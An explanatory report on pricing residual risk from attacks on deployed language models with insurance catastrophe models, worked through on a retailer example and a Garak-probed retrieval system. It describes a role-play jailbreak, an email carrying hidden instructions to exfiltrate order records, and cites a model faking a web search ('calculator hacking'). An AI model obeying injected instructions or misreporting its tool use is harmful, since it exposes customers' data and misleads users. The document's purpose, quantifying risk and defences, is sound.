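# Catastrophe modelling for attacks on AI systems: expected loss, loss exceedance curves and the pricing of residual risk

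## The losses to be priced and how insurers model catastrophes

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other events that are rare, very costly and hit many policyholders at once. A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that generates thousands of possible years of storms or earthquakes and calculates the damage each would do to the properties an insurer covers. The results give the average yearly loss and the chance of a far worse year. Insurers use these estimates to set premiums, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and decide how much capital to hold.

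Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, face a newer kind of loss, caused by people who manipulate the models. The companies add safeguards, but some attacks still get through and cause losses. Whether the insurers' method can price those losses depends on what they are and what data about them a catastrophe model requires.

### Three attacks on one assistant

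In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service assistant. It answers questions on the retailer's website, searches order and customer records, reads customers' emails, and can issue small refunds. The retailer is the deployer, meaning it runs a language model in its business and bears losses from it.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. For example, a visitor frames a request as role-play, and the retailer's assistant writes abuse about a named person under the retailer's logo. The retailer pays for handling the complaint, legal fees and lost business. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that jailbreaking a chatbot without tools produces bad text, while the same jailbreak of a connected system can lead to a command to read, write, send or execute.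 Since this assistant can issue refunds, a jailbreak can also cost the retailer money directly.

In a prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. Here the attacker never needs to open the chat window. An email to the support address contains a line telling the assistant to look up recent orders and send them to an outside address. The retailer pays to investigate, to tell the customers and perhaps to compensate them; the customers bear whatever fraud and nuisance nobody reimburses. (Natanzi and Tang use "prompt injection" more widely, for any attacker's text that a system treats as instructions, and call the version hidden in documents, emails or web pages "indirect".)

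A leakage attack makes a deployed system disclose confidential or personal data, and it may involve no trickery. If nobody has restricted which orders an assistant's search tool can fetch, a customer can see someone else's order by entering its number, even though the model is working as designed. Leaks can also expose the developer's standing instructions to the model, which matters little unless they contain something sensitive, such as a password.

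Jailbreaks, prompt injections and leakage overlap. The first two are methods and leakage is an outcome, so one incident can involve several of them. Natanzi and Tang, for example, describe a poisoned document whose disguised instructions extract the hidden prompt and then trigger a tool with too many privileges. An insurer that counted jailbreaks, injections and leaks separately would record such a loss more than once. Insurers also have to decide whose losses to count, because the retailer, its customers and the model's supplier each bear different costs. An insurer is exposed only to the policyholder's own costs and to what others can claim from the policyholder.

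### Defence layers and what they leave

The retailer would normally put several safeguards, or defence layers, around the model. Access control limits the assistant to the records of the customer who has logged in. Redaction removes card numbers and similar details before the text reaches the model. Input filters screen incoming text for known attack patterns, and output filters screen the replies. A guard classifier is a second model used only to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Human review requires an employee to approve actions such as large refunds before the assistant takes them.

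Each of these defences stops only some attacks. Natanzi and Tang observe that access control on the records does not protect a password in the model's standing instructions. Attackers also get past filters and guard models by changing the script, formatting or language of a request while keeping its meaning. Natanzi and Tang's survey concludes that such point defences "rarely compose", meaning that individually sensible safeguards rarely make a system secure when combined.

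A defence's effect on an insurer's losses depends on which part of an attack it addresses. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse a hospital assistant, similar to the retailer's, that reads patient records. They draw trees of the paths an attacker could take to reach a goal such as leaking those records. In their simplest example, the attacker first gains control of what enters the prompt, either by posing as an ordinary user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects instructions. Some controls make the first step harder (stronger authentication), some make the second harder (guardrails on prompts), and some reduce the damage if both succeed (narrowing the data within reach). In insurance terms, the first two kinds lower the frequency of losses, the expected number of loss events per year, while the third lowers their severity, the size of a loss when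 one happens. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a control as making a step harder, not removing it from the tree, so every portfolio of defences leaves some residual risk, which they weigh against the portfolio's cost.

That remainder is the residual risk, the amount of money a deployer must still expect to lose over a given period once all its defences are in place. Nagaraja and Bahsi score attack paths with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard rating for software flaws, and use the scores to rank the paths by how easily an attacker could exploit them. The ranking helps a hospital choose which control to buy first, but an insurer also needs the number of attacks per year and the cost per attack, which the ranking does not include. Test results lack these figures too. If one attempt in a hundred still succeeds against the retailer's assistant, the residual risk may be trivial or ruinous,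 depending on how many attempts are made and what a successful attacker can reach.

In insurance, a cover layer is the part of a loss, between a lower and an upper amount, that the insurer agrees to pay. If the retailer buys cover for losses between $1 million and $5 million and a leak costs it $3 million, the insurer pays $2 million and the retailer bears the first $1 million. Unlike a defence layer, which changes how often losses happen or how large they are, a cover layer changes only who pays for them.

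### Why insurers turned to simulation

Insurers have little need to simulate common losses. The primer on catastrophe models in *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, gives car insurance as the ordinary case, where accidents are frequent enough that past claims show how many to expect and what they cost. This works only where data are plentiful and the past resembles the future, and neither condition holds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

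Karen Clark, an actuarial researcher who built the first commercial hurricane model, argued in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986) that catastrophes in any one place are so far apart that the place changes between them. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or about $4.5 billion in 1985 prices, but estimates for a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. Most of the increase beyond inflation comes from people and buildings that were not there in 1906, so it could not have been predicted from the old claims alone.

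The industry largely ignored the new models until Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on 24 August 1992. A common rule of thumb was to double the largest past loss, which after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 gave about $8 billion, according to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025). Within days of Andrew, Clark's firm, AIR Worldwide, estimated insured losses of up to $13 billion, but insurers who worked from historical data did not believe the figure. The NAIC gives the final total as $15.5 billion. Several insurers failed, and Allstate, the second-largest US home insurer, paid out $500 million more than it had earned in Florida in 53 years of business, according to IPCC's *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*.

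*Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) notes that Andrew's winds were nearly the same as Hugo's. But Hugo had hit South Carolina, while Andrew hit Dade County, which alone had more than half as many people as that entire state. Some twenty quiet years had hidden how much property had accumulated in the path of an unremarkable storm. This is a caution against pricing AI attacks from the few years of incidents so far, because a short, calm record is weak evidence of low risk, particularly while the number of deployments is growing. The NAIC warns that claims history can also overstate future losses just after a large hurricane.

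*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the insurance industry's loose threshold for a catastrophe at hundreds of millions of dollars, so one retailer's leak would not count. Attacks on language models reach that scale mainly through accumulation, or many losses from a single cause. If one jailbreak works on a model that thousands of companies have deployed, their insurer may receive the claims together, as it would after a storm.

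### The four modules

A catastrophe model makes up for missing claims data by calculating losses from simulated events. In Clark's 1986 version, each simulated year starts with a number of hurricanes, drawn from a distribution that she fitted to 86 years of US weather records. In that time 113 hurricanes made landfall; 26 of the years had none and six had four. For each storm, the program draws a landfall location, central pressure, radius, forward speed and direction. It calculates the wind speed in each affected zip code, converts it into a percentage of damage and applies that percentage to the insured property there. Thousands of simulated years produce a distribution of annual losses.

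Modellers now divide this chain into four modules. According to Rohatgi (2026), in *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, there were originally three, and exposure was added as insurers gained detailed data on individual buildings. Each module has a rough counterpart in the retailer's assistant.

| Module | In a hurricane model | In a language-model deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Simulated storms: how often, where, how strong | Attacks: how many attempts a year, of what type and skill |
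| Exposure | Buildings: location, construction, insured value | Usage and data held: conversations, records within reach, actions the assistant can take |
| Vulnerability | Share of a building's value lost at a given wind speed | Attack success rate: the share of attempts that get past the defence layers |
| Financial terms | Deductibles, limits, reinsurance | Deductible, limit and exclusions in the deployer's policy |

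The financial terms carry over most easily, because a deductible applies to a data leak just as it applies to a lost roof. Deciding what counts as one event is harder. If the same malicious email extracts records on forty separate days, the retailer might owe its deductible once or forty times, depending on the wording of the policy. Health insurers already have this problem with wildfires. Rohatgi reports that symptoms from smoke can appear months later, which makes it hard to treat the claims as one event.

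Exposure can be measured, but only if someone asks for the data. In an interview with Johnson (2017), *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, Clark recalled that insurers before Andrew typically managed their business by premium and sent reinsurers no exposure data. Afterwards reinsurers demanded property values by county, then by zip code, and from the 2000s US insurers could supply exact coordinates. Geographic coordinates do not matter for AI deployments, which are exposed together through whatever they share, such as the underlying model, the guard classifier or the cloud provider. An insurer that does not record these cannot measure its own accumulation. The exposed assets are also harder to value, since a customer record has no equivalent of a house's rebuilding cost.

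Attack success rate is a less exact match for vulnerability than it appears in the table. A damage function gives the size of a loss, such as the percentage of its value that a house of a given type loses at a given wind speed. An attack success rate gives only the share of attempts that worked, so a rude sentence and a stolen database each count as one success. The vulnerability module for a language model therefore also needs the loss given a success, which the usual safety tests do not provide.

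The analogy is weakest for hazard. Storms obey equations of motion, so modellers can simulate physically possible storms that have never occurred. The Actuary contrasts them with terrorism, lawsuits and epidemics, whose outcomes depend on what people think and decide. In Clark's model, the wind at a given zip code depends on the storm and not on the buildings, so meteorologists can estimate the hazard and engineers the vulnerability without consulting each other. An attacker, however, can try ten retailers and concentrate on the one whose assistant gives way, so the success rate at each retailer helps to determine how many attacks it receives. Repeat events may differ too. Some earthquake models lower the chance of a second large earthquake on a fault once the first has released the stored energy, but a successful jailbreak may well make further attacks more likely because others copy it.

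None of this rules the method out, since commercial models already exist for terrorism and cyber attacks. But the NAIC notes that terrorism modellers rely on expert judgement and what-if scenarios because they lack data, and that cyber model vendors differ considerably in their scenarios and damage estimates.

### The argument in five premises

The case for pricing residual risk with a catastrophe model rests on five premises.

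1. An insurer can estimate frequency. For the retailer this means turning a success rate from a test into a number of successful attacks in a year of real use.

2. An insurer can estimate severity, including the rare and very expensive incident that a short claims record is likely to lack.

3. Defence layers combine by a known rule. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing.

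4. Losses are independent of one another, or the insurer knows how they depend. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that independence "fails sharply" when a shared foundation model breaks down, because every company using it has a claim at the same time. Knowing the dependence is the fallback, and there the data are missing: *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies actuarial methods to software subscriptions, sees no way to calibrate it except by analogy with events such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

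5. The rates hold for the policy period. Clark's model assumes that its frequency and severity variables have "stable (time independent)" distributions. In a hurricane model this is a fairly modest assumption, because it covers only the weather. Population, property values and building types all change, but they enter as inputs that the user can update. With language models the hazard itself may shift within the year, as attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

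If all five premises hold, an insurer can simulate a year of losses for the retailer, or for ten thousand deployers, and derive a premium from the result. An insurer that is wrong only about the fourth premise will still get the average loss right, because the average total loss for a group of policyholders is the sum of their individual averages whether or not their losses coincide. But it will misjudge the chance of a very bad year, which is the figure insurers lacked in 1992.

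## Expected loss, loss exceedance curves and probable maximum loss, worked through on one tested system

The compound Poisson model describes a year by how many losses happen and what each one costs. It can be used to calculate both the average yearly loss and the chance of a far worse year. The arithmetic is short for a simple case, and a 2025 experiment on a small language-model system, with and without defences, provides the figures.

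### The number of losses and their cost

Suppose the retailer has N leaks in a year, costing X1, X2 and so on. The year's total loss is

S = X1 + X2 + … + XN

or zero if nothing happens. In the compound Poisson model, N follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for events that happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. It has one parameter, λ (lambda), the expected number of events a year, and the chance of exactly n events is e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!. If the retailer has one leak every two years on average, λ is 0.5. It then has a 61% chance of a year without a leak, a 30% chance of exactly one and a 9% chance of two or more.

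The costs are random too. *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models*, from an open actuarial textbook, gives the usual assumptions that the costs are independent of one another, come from the same severity distribution, and do not depend on the number of events. Analysts can then study frequency and severity separately. Inflation, for example, raises the cost of each claim without making claims more common. These assumptions are less likely to hold when attackers copy earlier attacks or expose the same records twice.

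The average of the year's total is the expected annual loss:

E[S] = λ × E[X]

This is frequency times mean severity. The variance, which measures how far a year's total tends to stray from its average, has two sources. The cost of each event varies around its mean μ with variance σ², which contributes λσ². The number of events varies as well, and because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, this contributes λμ². Together they make

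Var[S] = λ × (σ² + μ²) = λ × E[X²]

This formula squares costs, so rare large losses affect the variance far more than the average. A retailer that averages four $10,000 leaks a year has the same expected annual loss, $40,000, as one that averages a single $400,000 leak every ten years. But the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $20,000 for the first retailer and about $126,000 for the second. An insurer that charged both the same premium would take on much more risk with the second.

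### The largest loss and the year's total

A loss exceedance curve gives, for each amount, the probability that the loss in a year exceeds it. "The loss" can mean the year's largest single loss or its total, and people often confuse the two. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) illustrates the difference with four simulated years. One year has no losses, two have a single loss of 100 each, and the fourth has losses of 500 and 300, so its largest loss is 500 and its total is 800. The probability of exceeding 500 is therefore zero for the largest loss and one in four for the total.

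The occurrence exceedance probability curve covers the largest loss in a year, and the aggregate exceedance probability curve covers the year's total losses. Insurers usually buy catastrophe reinsurance event by event, so they need the largest loss to decide how much cover to buy. A company that wants to know whether it could survive a bad year needs the total.

In the compound Poisson model the curve for the largest loss has a simple formula. The aggregate documentation's *Occurrence and Aggregate Probable Maximal Loss*, part of the manual for an actuarial software package, derives it by counting only the events above a given size. Say the retailer has 0.5 leaks a year and one leak in ten costs more than $1 million. Leaks above $1 million then happen at a rate of 0.05 a year. The chance of a year without one is e^(−0.05), or 95.1%, so the chance that the largest leak exceeds $1 million is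 4.9%. For any amount L,

P(largest loss > L) = 1 − exp(−λ × P(X > L))

The curve for the year's total loss has no similarly short formula, because it depends on the distribution of the sum of two costs, of three costs and so on, each weighted by the probability of that many events. Modellers usually simulate years of losses instead, and estimate the curve at L as the share of simulated years in which the total exceeds L.

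Homer and Li show that the two curves are identical if a year can never have more than one event, and close if two or more are very unlikely. The curves also converge at long return periods when the severity distribution has a thick enough tail, meaning that very large losses are not that rare, because a single event then almost always causes the extreme loss in a very bad year. When moderate losses are frequent, the year's total can be well above its largest single loss.

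### Probable maximum loss and tail value at risk

Few boards or regulators want a whole curve, so modellers usually report one or two points on it. The probable maximum loss (PML) is the loss at a chosen return period. For a return period of n years, it is the amount that the loss in any one year has a 1/n chance of exceeding. On the curve for the largest loss, setting the formula above equal to 1/n and solving gives

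P(X > PML) = ln(n / (n − 1)) / λ

As λ rises, the right-hand side falls, so the PML becomes a higher quantile of the severity distribution. A company with many losses a year is more likely to have an unusually expensive one.

According to Homer and Li, AM Best, which rates insurers, asks for the 100-year PML for wind and the 250-year PML for earthquakes. The EU's Solvency II rules use a 200-year return period. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) notes that PMLs feed into the formula US state regulators use to judge whether an insurer has enough capital.

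The term "probable maximum loss" (PML) is misleading, because a PML is neither the most probable loss nor the maximum one. It comes from fire underwriting in the early 1900s, where it meant the largest loss a building was likely to suffer if its protection systems worked. Underwriters called the loss from a fire in which those systems failed the maximum foreseeable loss. The aggregate documentation gives the example of a large office building, where the PML might be four to six floors and the maximum foreseeable loss everything within the four walls. This older distinction would suit a language model behind several defence layers. A modern PML does not separate the two cases, and it reflects failed defences only if the modeller has included such failures in the simulation.

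Clark complained in Carrier Management (2015) that people often describe the 100-year PML as the 100-year "event". The return period applies to the size of the loss, not the storm. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) notes that a rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cost less than a more common Category 3 that moves inland. Similarly, a sophisticated attack on the retailer may reach nothing of value, while a crude one empties the customer database.

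A 1-in-100 loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, however recently the last one occurred. The Lloyd's Market Association compares it to rolling one particular number on a hundred-sided die. An insurer covering ten unrelated combinations of region and hazard rolls ten dice a year, so it should expect a 1-in-100 loss in one of them about once a decade.

Unlike average losses, PMLs also can't be added across risks. In an example from the same guide, the 1-in-100 loss is about 11,000 for Californian earthquakes and 12,500 for US hurricanes, but only about 13,500 for both together, because their worst years rarely coincide. Adding PMLs can also understate the combined loss. If two deployers each have a 0.6% yearly chance of losing $1 million, the 1-in-100 loss of each is zero. The chance that at least one of them has the loss is 1.2%, so their combined 1-in-100 loss is $1 million.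 Woo (2002), in *Natural Catastrophe Probable Maximum Loss*, objects that such results discourage insurers from pooling risks, which is the main purpose of insurance.

A system can therefore have a PML of zero and still carry risk. *The power of tail risk metrics* (Llorente Garcia and Godfrey) modelled damage to 142 sites around the world and found a 1-in-200 loss of zero for the European sites, where damaging events happen about once in a thousand years or less often. Successful attacks on a well-defended AI system could easily be this rare.

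The PML also does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. A company whose worst 1% of years cost just over $1 million can have the same 1-in-100 PML as a company whose worst 1% would bankrupt it. Banks call the same kind of figure value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) make this objection to it in *Expected Shortfall* and propose averaging the losses in the worst cases instead. Insurers call that average tail value at risk.

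*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives the formal definitions. Value at risk at level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α, so a 1-in-100 PML is the value at risk at 99%. Tail value at risk is the average of all the values at risk from α upwards:

TVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

If the loss distribution has no jumps, tail value at risk is the mean loss in the years at or beyond the PML. It is also more stable than the PML in a simulation, where a few extreme years can shift a single point on the curve. Only 40 of 10,000 simulated years lie beyond the 1-in-250 loss. But the Lloyd's Market Association warns that tail value at risk depends on the quality of the model in the tail, where models "will always be fairly weak". Because it is an average, it also does not distinguish a tail of similar losses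 from one in which a single loss makes up nearly all of the total.

### A retrieval system with and without defences

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, applied exceedance curves to attacks on a language model. They built a retrieval system, in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The store held 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to imitate the much larger one.

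The attacks came from Garak, a tool that sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies. Moulton and colleagues used five families of these probes:

- Leakage probes, which they wrote themselves, try to extract personal data.
- Latent injection hides instructions in the retrieved text, which makes it prompt injection in the sense used so far.
- The family that the study calls prompt injection puts the instructions in the user's own message.
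- Divergence probes try to make the model repeat strings that the attacker supplies.
- In attack generation, a second model writes prompts designed to make the first one fail.

They ran the probes against the bare system and then with each of three controls added separately. The controls were access control, redaction of the retrieved passages with Microsoft's Presidio software, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which checks the model's finished reply against a list of rules and replaces any reply that breaks one with a safe answer. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

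| Attack | Trials | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moulton and colleagues turned these counts into probabilities using Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if there had been one more success and one more failure. They used it to avoid an estimate of exactly zero when no attack had succeeded. The estimated probability of leakage is 51/52 (98%) without a control and 1/52 (1.9%) with access control or redaction.

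They modelled the cost of a successful attack with triangular distributions, which rise from a minimum to a most likely value and then fall to a maximum, both in straight lines. They took the three values from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. For a leak, the values are $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. They then simulated 10,000 attacks of each kind, randomly drawing whether each one succeeded and, if it did, how much it cost.

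| Attack | Cost if it succeeds: minimum, most likely, maximum | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of personal data | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Latent injection | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
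| Divergence | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | $500, $5,000, $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total expected loss | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

The bottom row gives the return on control, which is the fall in expected loss divided by the cost of the control. Moulton and colleagues set that cost at $30,000 for all three controls. By their estimate, each dollar spent reduces expected loss by $9.83 for access control, $5.97 for redaction and $0.05 for NeMo Guardrails. They say Guardrails did poorly partly because it checks only the finished reply, after the model has already read the records, but that a better-tuned set of rules might do more.

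These figures can also be calculated directly, without the simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, which for a leak is $185,000. Multiplying by 51/52 gives $181,442, within a few hundred dollars of the simulated result. The exceedance curve for a single attack gives the chance of losing more than L, which is the chance that the attack succeeds times the chance that a successful attack costs more than L. A leakage attempt has a 27.5% chance of costing more than $250,000 without a control and a 0.5% chance with redaction.

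### What the returns depend on

Each simulated run is one attack, so the $313,712 total is the expected loss from one attack of each of the five kinds. The $30,000 is an annualised cost. Dividing one by the other gives a meaningful return only if the system faces exactly one attack of each kind a year. With ten of each a year, the return on access control would be about 98. With one of each every twenty years, it would be about 0.5, and the control would cost twice what it saved. Access control breaks even at roughly one round of the five attacks every ten years, and redaction at roughly one every six years.

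Redaction's benefit depends on the mix of attacks as well as their number, because nearly all of it comes from reducing leakage losses, which make up 58% of the total loss without controls. A deployer that faces many injected instructions but few attempts to extract personal data would get much less from redaction than the figure of 5.97 implies, even if the total number of attacks were the same.

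Every control was given the same price so that returns would differ only through the losses prevented. Ranking the controls by return is therefore the same as ranking them by loss prevented. A deployer choosing between controls would have to use its own prices.

The access control result has a more serious problem. Moulton and colleagues simulated access control by making the personal data unreachable during retrieval, rather than building a system that checks who is asking, so naturally nobody retrieved any. Real access control has to admit some people and refuse others, and it can fail if permissions are set too widely or a login is stolen. The experiment could not produce either failure. It also did not account for lost usefulness, since an assistant that cannot look up any records cannot do much of its job. It is less clear why removing the records should stop all 500 prompt injections,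 which arrive in the user's message and do not need the records. The researchers explain that access control denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model, but their description of the simulation mentions only the blocked data.

Some of the smaller differences in the table are due to chance. NeMo Guardrails let through at least as many attacks as the bare system in every family, so its true return on these results is zero or slightly negative, and the reported 0.05 is simulation noise. Access control and redaction both stopped all 50 leakage attempts, so their expected losses from leakage should both be $3,558 by direct calculation, but the table's figures differ by $528. Redaction's apparent saving of $1,390 in attack generation comes mostly from one fewer successful attack in 25 trials.

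The $3,558 residual risk from one leakage attempt comes entirely from Laplace's rule, which adds one success to the estimate even though the tests produced no leaks. If Moulton and colleagues had run 5,000 trials and again seen no leaks, the rule would have given a leak probability of 1/5,002 and a residual of $37. The longer test would have made the price of the remaining risk about a hundred times lower without any change to the control.

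Moulton and colleagues call Laplace's rule conservative, and it is more cautious than assuming that a control with no recorded failures will never fail. But 50 clean trials are weak evidence, because a control that let through 5.8% of attempts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping 50 in a row. At a 5.8% failure rate, the expected loss per attempt would be about $10,800, three times the figure from Laplace's rule. A careful insurer would use something closer to the higher figure or ask for more tests.

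The study also compared the controls only one at a time, though most deployers would combine them. Redaction had no effect on either kind of injection and access control still let through 18 of 160 latent injections, so a combination might do better than either control alone. The gain depends on whether the controls fail on the same attacks, which separate tests cannot show.

Finally, Moulton and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to get round particular controls. They ran each family of probes once per configuration, with the tool's standard settings. A real attacker who encountered redaction might look for records in a format that the software fails to recognise. The study also assumes that its model is representative of modern language models, which is a strong assumption for a distillation with 1.5 billion parameters. Its dollar figures are best read as a demonstration of the method.

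### From one attack to a year of attacks

The number of attacks is still missing. The illustration below, which is not part of Moulton and colleagues' study, uses the leakage case with redaction in place and an average of 20 attempts a year. That figure is invented, because estimating the real one is a separate problem. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/52, and a leak costs between $5,000 and $500,000, as before.

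The expected number of leaks a year is λ = 20/52, or about 0.385. The expected annual loss is 0.385 × $185,000, or about $71,000, with a standard deviation of about $134,000. There is no leak in 68% of years.

For the curve, the chance that a leak costs more than L is needed. For amounts above the most likely value of $50,000, the triangle gives

P(X > L) = (500,000 − L)² / (495,000 × 450,000)

The 1-in-100 loss is the amount L at which this probability equals ln(100/99)/0.385, or 2.6%, which gives about $424,000. For the 1-in-250 loss, the probability is 1.0% and the amount is about $452,000. The study's curve for a single attack would have given a 1-in-100 loss of about $160,000, because it allows for only one attempt.

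These figures are for the largest single loss in a year. The curve for the year's total loss is higher because about 6% of years have two or more leaks. The 1-in-100 total is roughly $560,000 and the 1-in-250 total is roughly $675,000. In this model a single leak can cost at most $500,000, but the year's total has about a 1.5% chance of exceeding that.

The results depend heavily on the success rate, which is estimated from 50 tests. The table compares the estimate above with two others, keeping the 20 attempts and the triangle unchanged.

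| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Leaks a year (λ) | Expected annual loss | 1-in-100 largest loss | 1-in-250 largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Laplace's rule after 0 in 5,000) | 0.004 | $740 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.9% (Laplace's rule after 0 in 50) | 0.385 | $71,000 | $424,000 | $452,000 |
| 5.8% (cautious estimate after 0 in 50) | 1.163 | $215,000 | $456,000 | $472,000 |

After 5,000 tests without a leak, the yearly chance of any leak falls just below 0.4%, so even the 1-in-250 loss is zero, although a leak could still cost $500,000. Increasing the yearly chance from 1.9% to 5.8% triples the expected annual loss but raises the 1-in-100 loss by less than 8%. Similarly, going from 20 to 200 attempts a year would multiply the expected annual loss by ten but raise the 1-in-100 loss only to $476,000.

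The PML barely changes because it is already close to the maximum of the triangular distribution. The curve stops at $500,000 only because someone chose that as the maximum. The Lloyd's Market Association makes the same point about hurricane models, whose most extreme modelled loss is just where the calculation stops. It says the real worst case for an insurer is "total loss".

Suppose that one leak in 200 costs $20 million, perhaps because it exposes the whole customer database and leads to lawsuits. Such a leak would happen about once in 520 years. It would raise the 1-in-100 largest loss only from $424,000 to $431,000, and the 1-in-250 loss from $452,000 to $465,000. But the expected annual loss would rise by about half, to $109,000, and the tail value at risk, here the average largest loss in the worst 1% of years, would rise from $449,000 to about $4.2 million. Running the same tests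 for much longer would not reveal whether such a leak is possible, because they measure how often probes succeed, not how much a leak costs.

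## Frequency: from a tested success rate to attacks per year

The retailer's loss curve rested on 20 leakage attempts a year, a figure with no evidence behind it, and on the assumption that every leak costs money. An insurer needs estimates of both. The expected number of losses a year, λ, is a product of three factors:

λ = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes a loss

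If the retailer faces 100,000 attempts a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and one success in 50 leads to a loss, it should expect two losses a year. If any one of these three figures is wrong by a factor of ten, λ and the expected annual loss will be too. A red-team test, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, measures only the success rate.

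### Evidence for the other two factors

An analyst can count attempted attacks in the logs of the deployer or the model's supplier. These logs contain every conversation, but someone has to decide which ones were attacks, and instructions hidden in an email are easy to overlook.

OpenAI has published rates of misbehaviour, though not of attacks, from its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they counted again in real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025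 and March 2026.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, so a million conversations would include 352 cases instead of the predicted 17.

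Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts with those from a more traditional test, which used prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the traditional test 54%. Prompts chosen for their difficulty help to find weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use. However, the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, which works well when little changes.

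The retailer cannot get its number of attempts from these figures. Most ChatGPT users are not attacking anything, and the sample left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, which is where a deployer's customers would appear. The researchers also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Public incident databases collect cases that became known, largely through press coverage and voluntary reports, so they record losses but not the attempts or deployments behind them. Ten recorded leaks could result from a thousand attempts or a billion. Companies also have reasons to keep leaks quiet. An insurer can treat the count as a minimum but cannot calculate a rate from it.

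There is even less evidence on the third factor, the chance that a success causes a loss. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting the severity of a jailbreak by the chance that somebody carries out the threat once the model has answered. The paper models this chance from the cost of carrying out the threat rather than observing it. It finds that models refuse expensive, unlikely threats more firmly than cheap, likely ones.

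If that pattern holds for a deployer, multiplying two averages gives too low a frequency. Suppose half of all attempts are easy to act on; 10% of them succeed, and 20% of those successes cause a loss. The other half are hard to act on; 2% succeed, and 1% of those successes cause a loss. The average success rate is 6% and the average loss rate is 10.5%, so multiplying them gives 0.63 losses per hundred attempts. The true figure is 1.01, because the attempts that succeed more often are also more likely to cause a loss when they succeed. The third factor therefore has to be estimated from successful attacks, not from a list of everything attackers might ask for.

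Chen and colleagues consider harm to anyone, not only to the policyholder. If a visitor tricks the retailer's assistant into writing abusive text and then closes the window, the attack would count as a success in the test, but the retailer would lose nothing.

### Repeated attempts and uneven prompts

A single percentage doesn't fully describe the second factor, because attackers can try again. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Now suppose that one prompt in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the rest never do. Testing each prompt once will again give an average success rate of 1%. But an attacker who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times will succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine in ten prompts never work.

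The result also depends on how the attacker spreads the tries.

| How the attacker uses 100 tries | Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | One prompt in ten succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 100 times | 63% | 10% |
| Ten prompts, ten times each | 63% | 49% |
| 100 prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |

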